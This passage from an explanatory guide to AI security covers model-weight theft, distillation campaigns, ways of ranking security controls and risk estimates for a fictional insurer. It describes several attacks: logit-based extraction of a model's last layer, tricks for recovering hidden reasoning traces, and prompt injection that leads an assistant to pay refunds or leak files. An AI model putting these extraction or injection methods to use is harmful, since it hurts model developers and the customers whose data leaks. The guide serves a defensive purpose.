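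In distillation, a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's answers. AI developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. An attacker who extracts a model this way still needs a starting model, computing power and skilled staff. The teacher's safeguards do not carry over to the student. The student improves mainly at the tasks the attacker asked about, although Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes internal research in which the gains spread to other subjects.

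An organisation that runs an open-weight model, which anyone may download, can usually disregard model theft. RAND notes that securing one copy of a public file has no value. The organisation should still check that nobody has altered its copy.

If the insurer fine-tunes an open model, it may have good reason to protect its own version from theft, even though the original is free. For example, if it fine-tuned the model on 20 years of fraud investigations, a fraud ring could use the stolen weights to test false claims until one passed. The weights might also contain claimants' personal details.

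### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 people, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. RAND then defined five classes of attacker by their resources and skill, estimated how feasible each method was for each class, and set a security level to match each class. The table gives the first four levels, each of which includes all the controls of the levels below it.

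| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets indiscriminately | Multi-factor login; least privilege; a record of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; tracking of copies; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard; approval by several people; decoys |
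| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; no personal devices near the machines |

SL5 is the security level meant to protect against top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for data centres. It describes these attackers as having "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art".

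RAND's levels help an organisation choose controls because each level is tied to a particular kind of attacker. The AI Controls Matrix marks which controls are relevant to model theft, and SAFE-AI's row on model exposure lists 15 controls, but neither shows whether the controls a company chooses would stop an amateur or an intelligence agency. The insurer could decide that its fraud model needs protection from criminals and its own staff but not from foreign governments. SL2 would then be too low because it leaves out insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The insurer could start with the SL3 measures that RAND stresses most against insiders, which are to give fewer people access and to make them work through software that won't export the model file.

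Insiders can also take knowledge that weight security does not protect. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that such knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation may be enough to pass some of it on.

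A hardware limit on outgoing data makes large models harder to steal, because the weights of the largest models take up terabytes, far more than the text they produce. Suppose a service sends out 10 billion tokens a day, or about 40 gigabytes of text, and the hardware lets no more than that leave. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 50 days to remove a two-terabyte model, and somebody would notice because customers would get no answers in the meantime. A thief who took only 1% of the allowance might go unnoticed but would need more than 13 years.

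These strict controls would make daily work harder for researchers who use the weights, because they would have to use a narrow interface, wait for approvals and leave their phones outside. A service that customers use over the internet also can't be fully cut off from it.

RAND's levels are based on expert judgement, not on tests of systems built to each level. The experts mostly agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed much more about states. RAND warns that public cases probably understate what states can do, because most of their operations never become known. It also says that assessing whether a real system meets a set of requirements is difficult and even controversial. If a supplier says it has reached SL3, the insurer should ask who checked, and whether the claim covers the supplier's research computers as well as the public service.

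### Recovering part of a model in 2024

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed that an outsider could extract exact numbers from a commercial model's weights using only its public interface.

To choose the next token, a language model first computes an internal list of *h* numbers. Its last layer multiplies that list by a fixed table, *W*, to produce one score for every token in the vocabulary. There may be tens of thousands of scores, but they can vary in only *h* independent directions because they all come from *h* numbers. An attacker who collects the full scores for more than *h* different prompts can count these directions and so learn *h*. The attacker can also recover *W* from the same data, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

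Some of the services let customers see the probabilities of the most likely tokens and raise or lower the score of any token. The attackers could work out the full list of scores, which the services did not provide, by raising the scores of different tokens in turn.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes an attack that recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. It showed that their hidden dimensions, the width of each model's internal representations, were 1,024 and 2,048. The attack also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the paper estimates that recovering that model's last layer would cost under $2,000 in queries. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. One suggested defence was to stop customers from using logit bias and log probabilities in the same request.

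One layer is not a usable model, so extracting one was not a cheap way to copy GPT-3.5. The attackers in the 2026 cases trained their own models on the answers of the models they targeted, so they did not need the original weights.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Its September report listed seven companies. The table shows how many exchanges Anthropic attributed to each company.

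| Company | February report | September report | Accounts mentioned in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | 5,380, for one set of relayed requests |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July | 273, for one ten-day operation |
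| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April | More than 1,500 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | No figure |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure; it bought transcripts | No figure |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that the accusation cited 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two counts should not be added.

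Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies mostly reached it through resellers that run thousands of accounts under false names. Alibaba's operators added to each request a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

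Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own and saved exchanges for training. Xiaomi replayed its users' saved conversations through Claude. This model theft also disclosed customers' data, including working passwords and, in Xiaomi's case, names and contact details from hundreds of users. An organisation that buys cheap access through a reseller or routing service runs a similar risk and should find out which company will receive its prompts.

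These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the firms it accuses and has long argued for limits on chip exports to China. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic does describe specific evidence, such as request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other developers have also complained, including Google, which cited an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, as Lawfare reports.

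### The government response

In April 2026 the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. According to ASIS International, it promised in a memo to share information about the campaigns with US companies and help them coordinate their defences, and was exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry Chinese laboratories much.

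In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI followed with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It named six companies: StepFun and five that are also in Anthropic's report. It recommended that developers detect suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share information with cloud companies and resellers. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

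The advisory supports Anthropic's general account but contains mistakes. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, though both came out later. The agencies also infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development. The number of queries reflects a company's effort but is weak evidence of how much its models improved. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last.

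### Identity checks on accounts

A provider can ask customers to prove their identity before granting access, or when their behaviour looks suspicious. Anthropic tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most. Anthropic can also demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail this check.

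Identity checks require honest customers to hand over documents and may make them wait for approval. A student without the right papers could lose access altogether. The provider also accumulates identity documents that are worth stealing.

Identity checks make each false account more expensive, but resellers can get around them with stolen cards and false identities. They sometimes also use keys stolen from legitimate companies that have already passed the check. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company, with no obvious link to its parent, to run its own reselling service. The service's customers could have been real people who had no idea that MiniMax wanted their conversations.

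This gives the insurer a small part in preventing extraction, even though it owns no model. It should store the key to its supplier's service securely, replace it regularly and set a spending limit. If someone steals the key and uses it to distill the supplier's model, the insurer may be charged for the queries and have its account banned.

### Limits on queries

Limiting the number of queries per account forces an attacker to use more accounts or take more time. RAND includes such a limit at SL3.

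Such a limit would probably achieve little alone, judging by Anthropic's figures. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account in total, which is modest for a business customer. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or at most about 860 per account. If Anthropic had allowed only 200 a day per account, Alibaba would have needed about 15,000 accounts to keep up that rate, and Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 at once.

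The same limit would seriously hinder honest programmers, because a coding agent can easily make hundreds of requests in a day. A provider could set higher limits for established customers than for new accounts, which would slow down a reseller that has to keep replacing banned accounts. But this would also restrict honest newcomers, such as a start-up that launches a product and suddenly needs a lot of capacity.

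Query limits suit the insurer's own assistant much better. Few customers ask more than ten questions about a claim, so a limit of 50 a day would inconvenience almost nobody. It would also stop strangers from using the assistant to get free access to the supplier's model.

### Detection of coordinated use

Since each account may seem ordinary, providers look for patterns across many accounts. Anthropic found DeepSeek accounts that shared payment methods and sent similar requests in coordinated bursts. One prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for such patterns and tries to trace accounts to an organisation so that it can ban them together.

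Some legitimate work looks much like a distillation campaign. If the insurer had its model summarise 50,000 old claims overnight, it would send a huge number of nearly identical prompts about one narrow subject. Anthropic blocks requests when it is confident that they belong to a distillation campaign, but its reports do not include a figure for legitimate customers blocked by mistake. A large customer can reduce the risk of being blocked by telling its supplier about unusual jobs in advance.

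Altering answers, as the agencies advise, harms honest customers more than blocking them does. A blocked insurer knows something is wrong and can complain. If the supplier quietly made its answers worse, the insurer might put 50,000 faulty summaries into its records and never learn why they were faulty. For uses in which errors matter, the contract should forbid the supplier from altering answers without notice.

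Detection also requires the supplier to keep records of what its customers do, but the insurer wants its prompts deleted quickly. As with the insurer's own logs, the supplier could keep account details, times and payment data for longer than the text of the prompts.

Attackers adapt to detection. Resellers mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Zhipu gave up on copying Claude Fable's hacking skills because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another US company's model that it considered less protected. Developers therefore need to guard their older models too, and a control that works for one company may just send attackers to another.

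SenseTime's transcript purchases are harder still to detect because it did not have to send the questions to Claude itself. It bought the transcripts from data vendors, which had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' applications. SenseTime also used Claude directly to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training, but banning it from Claude would not have stopped the purchases.

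### Less detail in outputs

Providers can also make each answer less useful for training other models. The 2024 attack relied on token probabilities, and the recent campaigns mostly targeted reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its answer. A model trained on these traces learns more than one trained only on final answers.

Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. The program that sends the request also receives a code, which Anthropic's servers use to find the original reasoning if the conversation continues. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the code, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning. Another company had Claude "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages. One laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and used the few that worked in a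 larger attack.

With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the messages that come before Claude's reasoning, because attackers often edited them to expose that reasoning.

Honest developers lose some useful features. It is harder to measure how confident a model is without token probabilities, and an engineer at the insurer who can't see the full reasoning has less information for working out why the assistant misread a policy. Developers with new accounts also can't shorten or correct earlier parts of a conversation as freely as before.

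A provider cannot remove everything useful for training from a model's answers, because customers pay for those answers. A correct program or a well-argued letter is a good training example even without the model's reasoning. The surest way to prevent extraction is to let fewer people use the model. Anthropic observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public. Restricting access also harms honest users the most, because almost none of them can use the model.

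### Where distillation ends and ordinary use begins

Anthropic and the US agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. Anthropic reserves the word "illicit" for large, covert campaigns to copy a model's abilities without permission. On this view, the wrong is mainly fraud. The companies used false identities and stolen cards to get a service the owner had refused to sell them, then used it to build a rival product. Anthropic adds that copies without safeguards may help people develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

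Critics reply that AI developers built their own models from other people's work, often without asking. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, and notes that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A distiller that pays for its queries has arguably given the developer more money than many writers received for their work in the training data. Motive is also in question. One analyst quoted by ASIS International says beliefs about how China's AI industry rose are shaping US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

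Using a stranger's stolen card is wrong even if the model's supplier has also behaved badly over training data. Without the fraud, it is less clear what to call the activity. Anthropic's September report also covers companies that used Claude to grade another model's answers, clean up data and write test problems. Many ordinary businesses do the same with a model they rent. The insurer might have a large model answer 10,000 typical questions, then train a small, cheap one on the replies for its call centre. It would not be competing with its supplier, but it could still breach its contract, so it should check the terms on using outputs for training before it starts.

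## How are controls ranked when there are too many to adopt?

A threat-to-control mapping can easily leave an organisation with 50 relevant controls and money for only ten. The usual solution is to give each control points for every threat it reduces, then rank controls by their totals. The US government's programme for approving cloud services did this with ordinary security controls in 2021, and RAND did it with AI controls in 2026. The method is simple, but it favours controls that help a little against many threats over controls that help a lot against a few.

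### FedRAMP's protection values

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, sets the security requirements for cloud services that US agencies use. A 2017 study found that a more agile approval process was feasible if somebody first established a defensible way to prioritise controls. FedRAMP developed one with .govCAR, a team at the US cybersecurity agency CISA that judges agencies' defences by how well they deal with known attacks. FedRAMP's *Threat-Based Risk Profiling Methodology* (2022) describes the second version of the method, which works like this:

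1. Split each control in SP 800-53 into its separate requirements, called control items.
2. Take each item and each attacker technique, and rate how well the item protects against the technique, detects it and helps the organisation respond. The main ratings are limited, moderate and significant.
3. Turn the three ratings into numbers and multiply them by 0.4 for protection, 0.3 for detection and 0.3 for response.
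4. Add the three results, and multiply the total by the technique's "heat map" value.
5. Add up the results for all the techniques to get the item's protection value.
6. Combine the values of the items into one value for the control.

For a single item, steps 3 to 5 amount to this formula:

PV = Σₜ Hₜ × (0.4 Pₜ + 0.3 Dₜ + 0.3 Rₜ)

PV is the protection value, and *t* stands for each technique. *P*, *D* and *R* are the numbers for protection, detection and response, and *H* is the heat map value, which CISA supplied. FedRAMP wanted to favour controls that work against the most prevalent threats, so a higher *H* presumably means a more common technique.

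FedRAMP illustrates the last step with AC-2, the control for managing user accounts. Eight of its 11 items have a protection value of 63.25, and the other three have 20.63. FedRAMP adds each distinct value once, so AC-2 gets 63.25 + 20.63 = 83.88. Adding all 11 values would give about 568, and a control could then rank higher just because NIST had written it in more parts.

Experts from several agencies and their contractors produced the ratings using a form of the Delphi method, in which participants exchange ratings and reasons until the group agrees. The first round of scoring, against a National Security Agency list of more than 200 techniques, took almost a year. After that list was discontinued, the team switched to version 8.2 of MITRE's ATT&CK, which has 686 pairs of tactic and technique. With three ratings for each pair, a single item could need 2,058 ratings.

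To save work, the team started from a mapping of SP 800-53 controls to ATT&CK published in December 2020 by MITRE Engenuity, a foundation set up by MITRE. The mapping left out some families of controls. The team gave some of the missing controls the mapping of a similar control, and scored others afresh by looking for particular techniques they would hinder. For optional additions to a control, the team either kept the control's score or assigned a new one with a written reason. Reusing mappings was sensible, but an error in the original could spread to every control that inherited from it.

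### What FedRAMP meant to do with the scores

FedRAMP suggested that an organisation could set a threshold and have its assessors check only the controls that score above it. This would save a lot of money but leave the low-scoring controls unchecked, including any that a particular system depends on.

The scores could also help FedRAMP choose controls for later baselines and help agencies decide which faults to fix first. FedRAMP presents all of these as potential uses. It does not report testing whether systems with higher scores suffer fewer breaches, so the white paper is better evidence of how to rank controls than of whether following a ranking improves security.

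FedRAMP also planned to combine the scores with assessment results to show how mature a system's defences were. In its example, an organisation has fully implemented one control, 80% of a second and 73% of a third, and gets a maturity level of 84%, the simple average of the three. This step therefore apparently gives powerful and minor controls equal weight.

The insurer could not use FedRAMP's scores for its assistant's AI threats, because they are based on ATT&CK, which covers attacks on ordinary networks and not prompt injection. It would need new ratings against a list such as ATLAS. Rating SAFE-AI's 100 controls against about 101 ATLAS techniques, with three ratings for each pair, would take about 30,300 judgements. At 30 seconds each, one person would need more than six working weeks, and a group that discussed its disagreements would need far longer.

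### Why adding up favours broad controls

Suppose the insurer can afford two of these three controls: software that monitors prompts and answers, a daily staff review of the logs, and a limit on the tools the assistant can use. Suppose also that the four threats are equally common. The ratings below are invented and run from 0 (no effect) to 3 (strong effect).

| Threat | Monitoring | Daily log review | Limit on tools |
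|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Sensitive data disclosure | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Poisoned documents | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | **7** | **6** |

Monitoring ranks first although it is not strong against any threat, and the only strong control in the table, the limit on tools, ranks last. The insurer would buy monitoring and the log review, neither of which would stop a hidden instruction from making the assistant email customers' records to a stranger.

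The ranking also depends on which numbers stand for the ratings. If a strong effect counts as 9, a middling one as 3 and a weak one as 1, monitoring gets 12 points, the log review 10 and the limit on tools 18. The order is now different, although the experts' opinions have not changed and both scales put strong above middling. There is no obvious way to decide whether a strong effect should count one and a half times as much as a middling one or three times as much.

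The ranking also depends on how the threats are weighted. If the insurer keeps the original scale but counts injection and disclosure three times as heavily as the other two threats, the limit on tools scores 18 and monitoring scores 16.

A sum also ignores overlap. The log review would mostly find what the monitoring had already found, yet it gets full credit. One remedy is to choose controls one at a time and credit each new one only for improving on the best rating so far against each threat. Once the insurer has monitoring, the log review adds nothing, while the limit on tools adds one point against injection and one against disclosure, so the insurer would choose the limit. This rule undervalues the log review a little, since a person reading the logs will sometimes notice what the software missed.

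FedRAMP's weights create a further problem even when only one technique is considered. A control that blocks the attack completely but does nothing else gets 40% of the maximum score, while one that is excellent at detection and response but prevents nothing gets 60%. This might suit a large network, where an intruder may need weeks to find anything valuable and the defenders have time to react, but it suits an assistant that can send email much less well.

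### RAND's ranking of AI controls

RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, February 2026) gives developers, security specialists and policy staff written guidance and an interactive tool that recommends controls based on the user's answers. The guidance sets a baseline of controls for every system, then ranks controls for each stage of a system's life, from design to operation.

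RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* ranks controls by how much risk they could reduce. It links each control to threats from published lists and calculates a weighted sum of those threats. Most of the threats come from three OWASP lists, which cover language models, machine learning and APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another). The rest come from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning.

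The explanation does not include the weights, so a reader cannot repeat the calculation. RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) describes ratings, from low to high, for how difficult an attack is and how much harm it would do. RAND does not say that it used these ratings as weights in the ranking, though they would be a natural choice.

The table shows the five controls that RAND ranks highest for a model in operation. The threat counts come from the longer tables in RAND's *Operate*, an appendix to the guide.

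| Rank | Model used inside the organisation | Threats | Model in a product for outsiders | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor and audit interactions with the model | 19 | Validate inputs strictly | 11 |
| 2 | Validate inputs strictly | 11 | Monitor and audit interactions with the model | 9 |
| 3 | Use firewalls, gateways and separate network zones | 8 | Use firewalls, gateways and separate network zones | 8 |
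| 4 | Encrypt data in transit | 8 | Protect keys, credentials and certificates | 6 |
| 5 | Assess the model's security regularly | 6 | Document and review changes to data, code and settings | 6 |

Counting the threats each control covers would have produced both lists. The weights make a difference only where controls are tied, for example when choosing two of the three outside-product controls that cover six threats each.

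Interface monitoring (II.SML-1) ranks first for internal use because it is listed against 19 threats, including all ten on OWASP's API list. Managing resources so that no user can slow down the service (II.RMRL-2) is listed against only two, the fewest in the table. Even if this control works very well, that would not raise its rank.

RAND's ranking of controls for protecting model weights does not follow the number of threats listed for each control. RAND's *Deploy* lists four threats beside each of the six top controls, which are mainly encryption and access restrictions. It lists five beside regular integrity checks and six beside a control that combines encryption with differential privacy, but neither is in the top group. Either the scoring weights had more influence here or the team used its own judgement. The ranking is reasonable if theft is the main worry, because access limits do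 more to stop a thief than differential privacy does.

### Overlaps and missing links in RAND's tables

Four of those six top controls for model weights are forms of encryption. One encrypts the weights and restricts who can open them, another encrypts them in storage and in transit, a third protects them during training, and a fourth uses special hardware. A company that worked down the list would adopt several forms of encryption before it reached the control that isolates storage from outside access, which is not in the top group. Since the weights must be decrypted for the model to run, more encryption in storage would do little to stop an insider with access to the running system.

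The threats overlap as well, because RAND merged lists from different sources. "Model theft" on one OWASP list, "model stealing" on another and "model extraction" from BIML are largely the same threat. A control against theft can therefore get credit three times, while a control that limits excessive agency gets credit for that threat only once.

Missing links can push a useful control too far down the ranking. RAND links a limit on the number of requests (II.RMRL-1) to denial of service and two API threats, but not to model theft. Yet RAND's 2024 study of weight security included query limits among its controls. Adding the three names for model theft would raise the control's count of linked threats from three to six, enough to tie for fifth among the controls for internal use. SAFE-AI, by Kressel and colleagues, omits the same link, so it is easy to miss.

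The age of RAND's list probably contributed. Its numbering follows OWASP's 2023 edition, which still listed model theft and denial of service separately and had no heading for weaknesses in retrieval stores. A control that protects the insurer's store therefore gets no points for its main purpose.

Simply adding the missing link to the table would instead overrate query limits. They would get as much credit against theft as securing the weights, although Anthropic's figures suggest that query limits alone do little against resellers with thousands of accounts.

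The ranking also undervalues limits on what a model can reach. The relevant control for internal use (II.NSS-2), which restricts a model's access to networks, internal services and APIs, is listed against only four threats. Prompt injection is not one of them, which is correct in the narrow sense that the restriction limits the damage from an injection but does not prevent one. Strict input validation is a less dependable defence against injection, yet it is listed against 11 threats and ranks second.

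Neither RAND's sum nor FedRAMP's protection value includes cost, although organisations usually rank controls because they are short of money. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, is one of RAND's top five controls for data in the design stage. It protects confidentiality well but is usually very slow, and a small company would get more from correcting its folder permissions. An organisation should at least write a rough price beside each score before it chooses.

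### In defence of adding up

RAND calls its order "a starting point for consideration" and warns that an organisation's own risks may differ. Some narrow controls are compulsory whatever their score. For example, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* requires any model used inside an organisation to have restricted access to internal services.

This works well for internal systems but less well for the insurer's public assistant. The baseline for outside products includes "minimum necessary privileges" but not the specific restriction on networks and internal services, which a public assistant needs at least as much as an internal one.

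RAND's *Considerations for High-Risk AI Systems* describes a separate library of controls for high-risk systems, ranked by potential consequence rather than by the sum. A narrow control is therefore more likely to rank high if it prevents something disastrous.

Breadth also has value because every list of threats is incomplete. A control that works against 19 known threats will probably help somewhat against a twentieth that nobody has thought of. If attackers find a new way to misuse the insurer's assistant, monitoring may reveal unusual activity that a filter for known attacks might miss. This is a reason to have some monitoring, but hardly a reason to buy a second monitoring product before limiting the assistant's tools.

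The most persuasive defence of scoring controls is that people have to rank them somehow. Without scores, a company may choose controls based on its most confident engineer's preference or the latest sales demonstration. A table of ratings lets a colleague ask the reason for a particular number, and FedRAMP's scorers had to record their reasons. This defence is weaker for RAND's ranking because the weights do not appear beside it, so readers cannot challenge them.

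The insurer could use a score to draw up a shortlist and leave the final choice to people. It would first adopt the essential controls, such as limiting the assistant to the logged-in customer's file, and then score the others on two or three different scales, as in the invented example. Controls that rank near the top on every scale are safe choices, so the managers can spend their meeting on those whose rank changes between scales. They should also check that each of their worst threats has at least one strong control against it, because high total scores don't guarantee this.

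### Would two teams produce the same mapping?

All of these calculations start from opinions about which controls reduce which threats. If two competent teams would fill in the table differently, the ranking depends partly on which team does it. FedRAMP's procedure was designed to produce one agreed answer, and its white paper does not report how much the experts initially disagreed. A protection value of 63.25 may be less precise than it looks, because it is calculated from ratings such as "limited" and "moderate" on which people may have disagreed.

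RAND's tables allow a rough check because 21 controls appear in nearly the same words in both the table for internal use and the table for outside products. The tables list different threats for 12 of these controls, but overall they share about three quarters of the marks, and most of the differences are small.

Interface monitoring is the big exception, with 19 threats in the table for internal use and nine in the table for outside products. The shorter list leaves out sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, although a customer-facing assistant can also leak data or misuse its tools. Some of the differences may be deliberate, since the two settings differ. But if the shorter list were also right for internal use, input validation would rank first instead of monitoring.

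An organisation can test its mapping by having two people fill in the table separately. It should compare only the boxes that at least one of them marked, because most boxes are empty and counting them inflates the agreement. Suppose two engineers at the insurer compare 50 controls with 20 threats, which gives 1,000 boxes. Each marks 100 boxes, and 40 of the marks coincide. They agree on 880 of the 1,000 boxes, or 88%, but on only 40 of the 160 that at least one of them marked, or 25%.

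The same test would work for a mapping produced by a language model, which could fill in 1,000 boxes in minutes. The insurer could have an engineer map a sample of the controls without seeing the model's answers, then compare the engineer's marks with the model's. Agreement between two models would be weaker evidence, because both may have learned from the same published mappings and repeat the same omissions.

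## How does the mapping feed a risk assessment?

The core of a risk assessment is estimating how often each threat will cause a loss, how large the loss will be and how much of it a control would prevent. An organisation needs these estimates to judge whether the control is worth its price, because neither a threat-to-control mapping nor a ranking shows this.

Suppose the insurer has extended its assistant, which can now pay refunds. The insurer still rents the main model and searches its own retrieval store, but it has also fine-tuned a small open model on old claims to pick out new ones that need an investigator. All the insurer's figures below are fictional.

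### Which threats apply

The OWASP AI Exchange's *0. AI Security Overview* sets out a procedure for risk assessment. The Exchange is a free online guide written by more than 170 specialists and is separate from OWASP's Top 10. The procedure starts with questions about the system, and the assessor uses the answers to decide which threats apply before rating them. The table applies the main questions to the insurer.

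| Question | The insurer's answer | Threats to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker give the model input, and could the output do harm? | Yes, customers type to it and it can pay refunds | Direct prompt injection |
| Does the system put untrusted data into the prompt? | Yes, customers' uploads | Indirect prompt injection |
| Who trains or fine-tunes the model? | The supplier trains the main model; the insurer fine-tunes the claims model | A poisoned model from the supplier; poisoning of the insurer's own training data |
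| Does the system add stored data to the prompt? | Yes, from the retrieval store | Tampering with the store; leaks from it |
| Does a model classify things? | Yes, the claims model | Evasion, such as wording a false claim so that it looks harmless |
| Has the organisation fine-tuned a model that is valuable or open to evasion? | Yes, the claims model | Model theft |
| Is the input sensitive? | Yes, it includes medical details | Leaks of prompts at the insurer or the supplier |

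The answers can shorten the list a good deal. An organisation doesn't need to stop attackers from reconstructing its training data if that data isn't sensitive. The Exchange regards indirect prompt injection as a theoretical threat that needs no treatment if the organisation is only worried about a leak and the system has no way to send data to an attacker.

That last answer is easy to get wrong because a link or picture in the model's output can carry data out, as in EchoLeak. The insurer's engineers should list every route by which data can leave before anyone rules out the threat.

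The Exchange has further questions for systems with a retrieval store. One is what the software does when a permission check fails. If it then searches without the check, an attacker can bypass the permissions by making the check fail. Another is whether deleting a document also deletes the fragments, index entries and saved answers made from it. An insurer with poor answers should expect less protection from its retrieval permissions.

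### Who is responsible, and how likely is an attack?

The organisation decides who has to deal with each remaining threat. The supplier protects the main model, and the insurer protects its store, its claims model and its refund tool. The roles in the AI Controls Matrix can help divide this work. If a supplier will not explain how it handles a threat, the OWASP AI Exchange lists three options for the customer: accept the risk, add its own protection or avoid the supplier.

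In the Exchange, settling responsibility comes after rating the risks. The insurer might do better to settle responsibility first, because it can estimate the chance of a leak from its own data store far better than the chance that someone has poisoned its supplier's training data.

Likelihood depends on who can reach the system, how many of them there are, what skills and money they have, what they would gain and whether they would get caught. It also depends on the system's weaknesses and on past incidents. A lack of motive can rule out an attack that is technically easy. The Exchange gives the example of a patient whose doctor uses a model to diagnose skin disease from a photograph. The patient normally has no reason to fool the model, but might have one if a false diagnosis would support a claim for compensation. At the insurer, every customer can reach the assistant and could gain money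 from a false refund, so a high likelihood estimate for injection is reasonable.

The organisation can reduce a risk with controls, transfer it, avoid it by not using AI for the task, or accept it. Insurance is the usual way to transfer a risk. The Exchange also lists transfer learning and federated learning as ways to transfer risk, which must be a mistake, since both are methods of training a model and neither shifts losses to anyone else.

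To reduce a risk, the organisation looks up controls in the OWASP AI Exchange's own mapping, the "periodic table". The 2025 version of the Exchange lists monitoring, query limits and access control as controls against copying a model through its answers. RAND's guide and SAFE-AI both omit the link between query limits and model theft, so it is worth consulting more than one mapping.

The Exchange advises weighing each control's cost against its effectiveness and the level of the risk, and starting with the highest risks and the cheapest controls. It gives no formula. It mentions that organisations commonly use a heat map, a coloured grid of likelihood against impact.

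### The insurer's expected losses

A more exact method is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which expresses a risk as how often losses occur and how much money each one costs. Multiplying the two gives the expected yearly loss, which is the average over many years. According to *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026), FAIR is one of the most established quantitative methods, and the main risk standards don't prescribe any single way to estimate the frequency or the cost.

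| Threat | What a loss looks like | Losses a year | Cost of each | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Someone tricks the assistant into paying false refunds | 4 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Sensitive data disclosure | Customers' files leak | 0.2 | $1,500,000 | $300,000 |
| Data poisoning | False documents or training examples lead to wrong payments | 0.1 | $400,000 | $40,000 |
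| Model theft | Fraudsters copy the claims model and practise on it | 0.02 | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| **Total** | | | | **$430,000** |

A frequency of 0.2 means one loss in five years. Each incident appears in only one row, so a leak that began with a hidden instruction counts only as disclosure.

The mapping now supplies the candidate controls. For each one, the insurer estimates the share of the loss that it would prevent.

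| Control | Threat | Reduction in loss | Yearly saving | Yearly cost | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff approval of refunds | Prompt injection | 80% | $64,000 | $30,000 | $34,000 |
| Permissions on retrieval | Disclosure | 60% | $180,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Vetting of documents | Poisoning | 50% | $20,000 | $25,000 | –$5,000 |
| Query limits | Model theft | 30% | $3,000 | $5,000 | –$2,000 |

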